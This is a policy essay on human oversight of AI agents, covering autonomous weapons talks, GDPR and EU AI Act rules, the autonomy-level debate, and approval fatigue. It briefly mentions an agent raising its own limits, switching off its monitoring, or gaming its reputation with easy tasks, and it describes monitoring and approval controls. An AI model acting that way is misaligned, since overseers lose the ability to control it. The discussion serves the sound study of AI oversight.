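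Countries are further apart on other autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN-backed conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without a commitment to binding rules. Governments agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 countries supported a binding agreement midway through the conference, but the conference's rules let a single country block a decision.

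Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. ABC News reports that both countries want more freedom to develop AI weapons. Not all UN members, therefore, support the UN leadership's call for binding rules.

The test supports requiring a human decision before a weapon attacks people, because a death is irreversible, there may be no time to stop the attack, and enemies will try to deceive the system. Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers also make terrible mistakes. Those mistakes are a reason to give people better information and checks, but they aren't enough to justify removing the human decision without strong evidence that the weapon works well against an enemy trying to fool it.

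### Decisions that the law keeps for people

Some acts can't legally be delegated, such as swearing an oath as a witness. Under the Restatement of Agency, if someone else performs such an act, it doesn't count as the principal's.

More often, the law lets software take part but requires human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The regulation allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

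European data protection authorities expect a human reviewer to have the authority and ability to change an automated decision, so a company can't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve" on every result. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agent that only makes recommendations may therefore fall under the rule.

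Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Two qualified people must also separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

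The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so a company should check which date applies to its system. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018. Both could affect an agent that rejects job applicants, but neither would normally prevent the release agent from fixing a bug.

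Legal duties can also leave a person responsible for a process they can't control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against using people as a "moral crumple zone", blamed for outcomes they have no real power to change. An approver needs enough time, information and authority to refuse.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond set limits. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, a program displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it selects a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

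Mitchell and colleagues compare the benefits and risks of agent autonomy for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but errors can compound, and an agent that writes new code may do things its developers didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify these risks, and they prefer agents that leave people some control. Their evidence comes from product descriptions, surveys, news reports and earlier research, so it doesn't measure how much harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

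Tomašev and colleagues would instead match an agent's authority to the task. They consider 11 characteristics of the task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could verify the result and whether the effects are reversible. For routine, reversible work, a trusted agent could have standing permission. For high-stakes work, it would receive permission only for the duration of the task, sometimes with human approval. It would also have to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. If monitoring detected suspicious behavior, the system would cancel the agent's tokens and those of the agents below it.

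The two proposals are closer than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues accept partly autonomous agents, while Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people will ever choose to trust agents with moral decisions. They disagree mainly over whether good controls and a good record could justify giving an agent very broad freedom. Tomašev and colleagues allow for that possibility, with suitable safeguards.

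Whether an agent writes its own code is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The release agent writes and runs code, but it can do little damage because it runs on an isolated machine with narrow tokens. An agent that only chooses the amount and recipient for a payment tool ranks lower on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, yet it could empty a bank account. Their definition handles this better than their levels, because it refers to code that goes beyond set limits. The important question is then whether the agent can change those limits.

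A weakness of grading is that companies may keep raising the grade. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that pressure to be productive tends to increase delegation. It recommends recording each delegation, its level of autonomy and the reasons for it, and making it easy to give work back to people. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Success on thousands of reversible tasks is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with a rare irreversible one.

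Grading authority by task is generally better than a broad ban because it allows useful work that a ban would prevent. But even a high grade shouldn't give an agent authority over the grading system itself. An agent that can raise its own limits or switch off its monitoring is no longer bound by the controls that were supposed to justify its freedom, however good its record.

### When human approval works badly

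People who have to approve too many actions may stop reading the requests. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend that agents ask for approval before making consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects someone other than the user.

Waghmare and Sufi's results give an idea of the burden that approval requests create. They applied their rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on two public tests. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the rules would have produced 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 successful runs, only 119 would have finished without a request.

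Asking only about the most serious actions would have reduced the total to 1,087, but it would have led to a request in only 9 of the 29 successful attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action. The full rules would have required a request in all 29. Eleven of those requests depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data, so this result may not carry over to other settings. A person who is asked may also approve the action.

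Fewer requests can still be safer if people read them more carefully. Suppose an approver gets 100 requests a day, one of which is harmful, and catches it 30% of the time. A filter passes on only ten requests, and the approver then catches 90% of the harmful ones they see. Even if the filter misses one harmful request in five, the company stops:

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

These figures are illustrative, and a company would have to measure its own. It could do so by occasionally including a harmless test request that the approver should reject.

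Many developers give outsiders little information about their controls. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, guides and other public documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the tools, but only 6 clearly described where checkpoints were placed, and only 2 clearly described recovery. The developers may have controls they didn't describe, so these figures don't measure how safe their agents are.

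#### When there is no time to ask

Waiting for approval can be dangerous during an attack. A warship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a company's security team may be asleep when someone steals an access token. In both cases, a person can approve the system's response in advance, within limits. The ship's system could be allowed to intercept missiles in a particular area while the crew has it switched on, but not to attack people.

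A security agent, like a security engineer, could have authority to suspend a suspicious token for an hour, but not to delete the account or break into the attacker's computer. The agent's speed is useful, and a suspension is easy to reverse. Speed doesn't justify letting an agent launch a nuclear weapon, because a fast mistake would be far worse than a delay.

#### When the human is wrong

People can be less accurate than an agent and still be useful as approvers. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong action 1% of the time, and the approver fails to notice 5% of these. If the approver's mistakes are independent of the agent's, the chance that a wrong action goes through is:

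0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

If the approver relies entirely on the agent's summary, the chance may stay close to 1 in 100. So the release manager should see the evidence as well as the agent's assurance that everything is ready.

Requiring human approval can also make things worse if people often block good actions, as in the off-switch game. For frequent, reversible decisions where the agent performs better, it makes sense to let the agent act and have someone check a sample afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues add that people lose their skills when agents do all the routine work. They suggest sometimes giving people tasks an agent could do, so that people can still judge the difficult cases.

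Human error is a good reason to limit people's authority too. A tired engineer can delete the last backup as easily as an agent can, so the delay and the second approver should apply to both.
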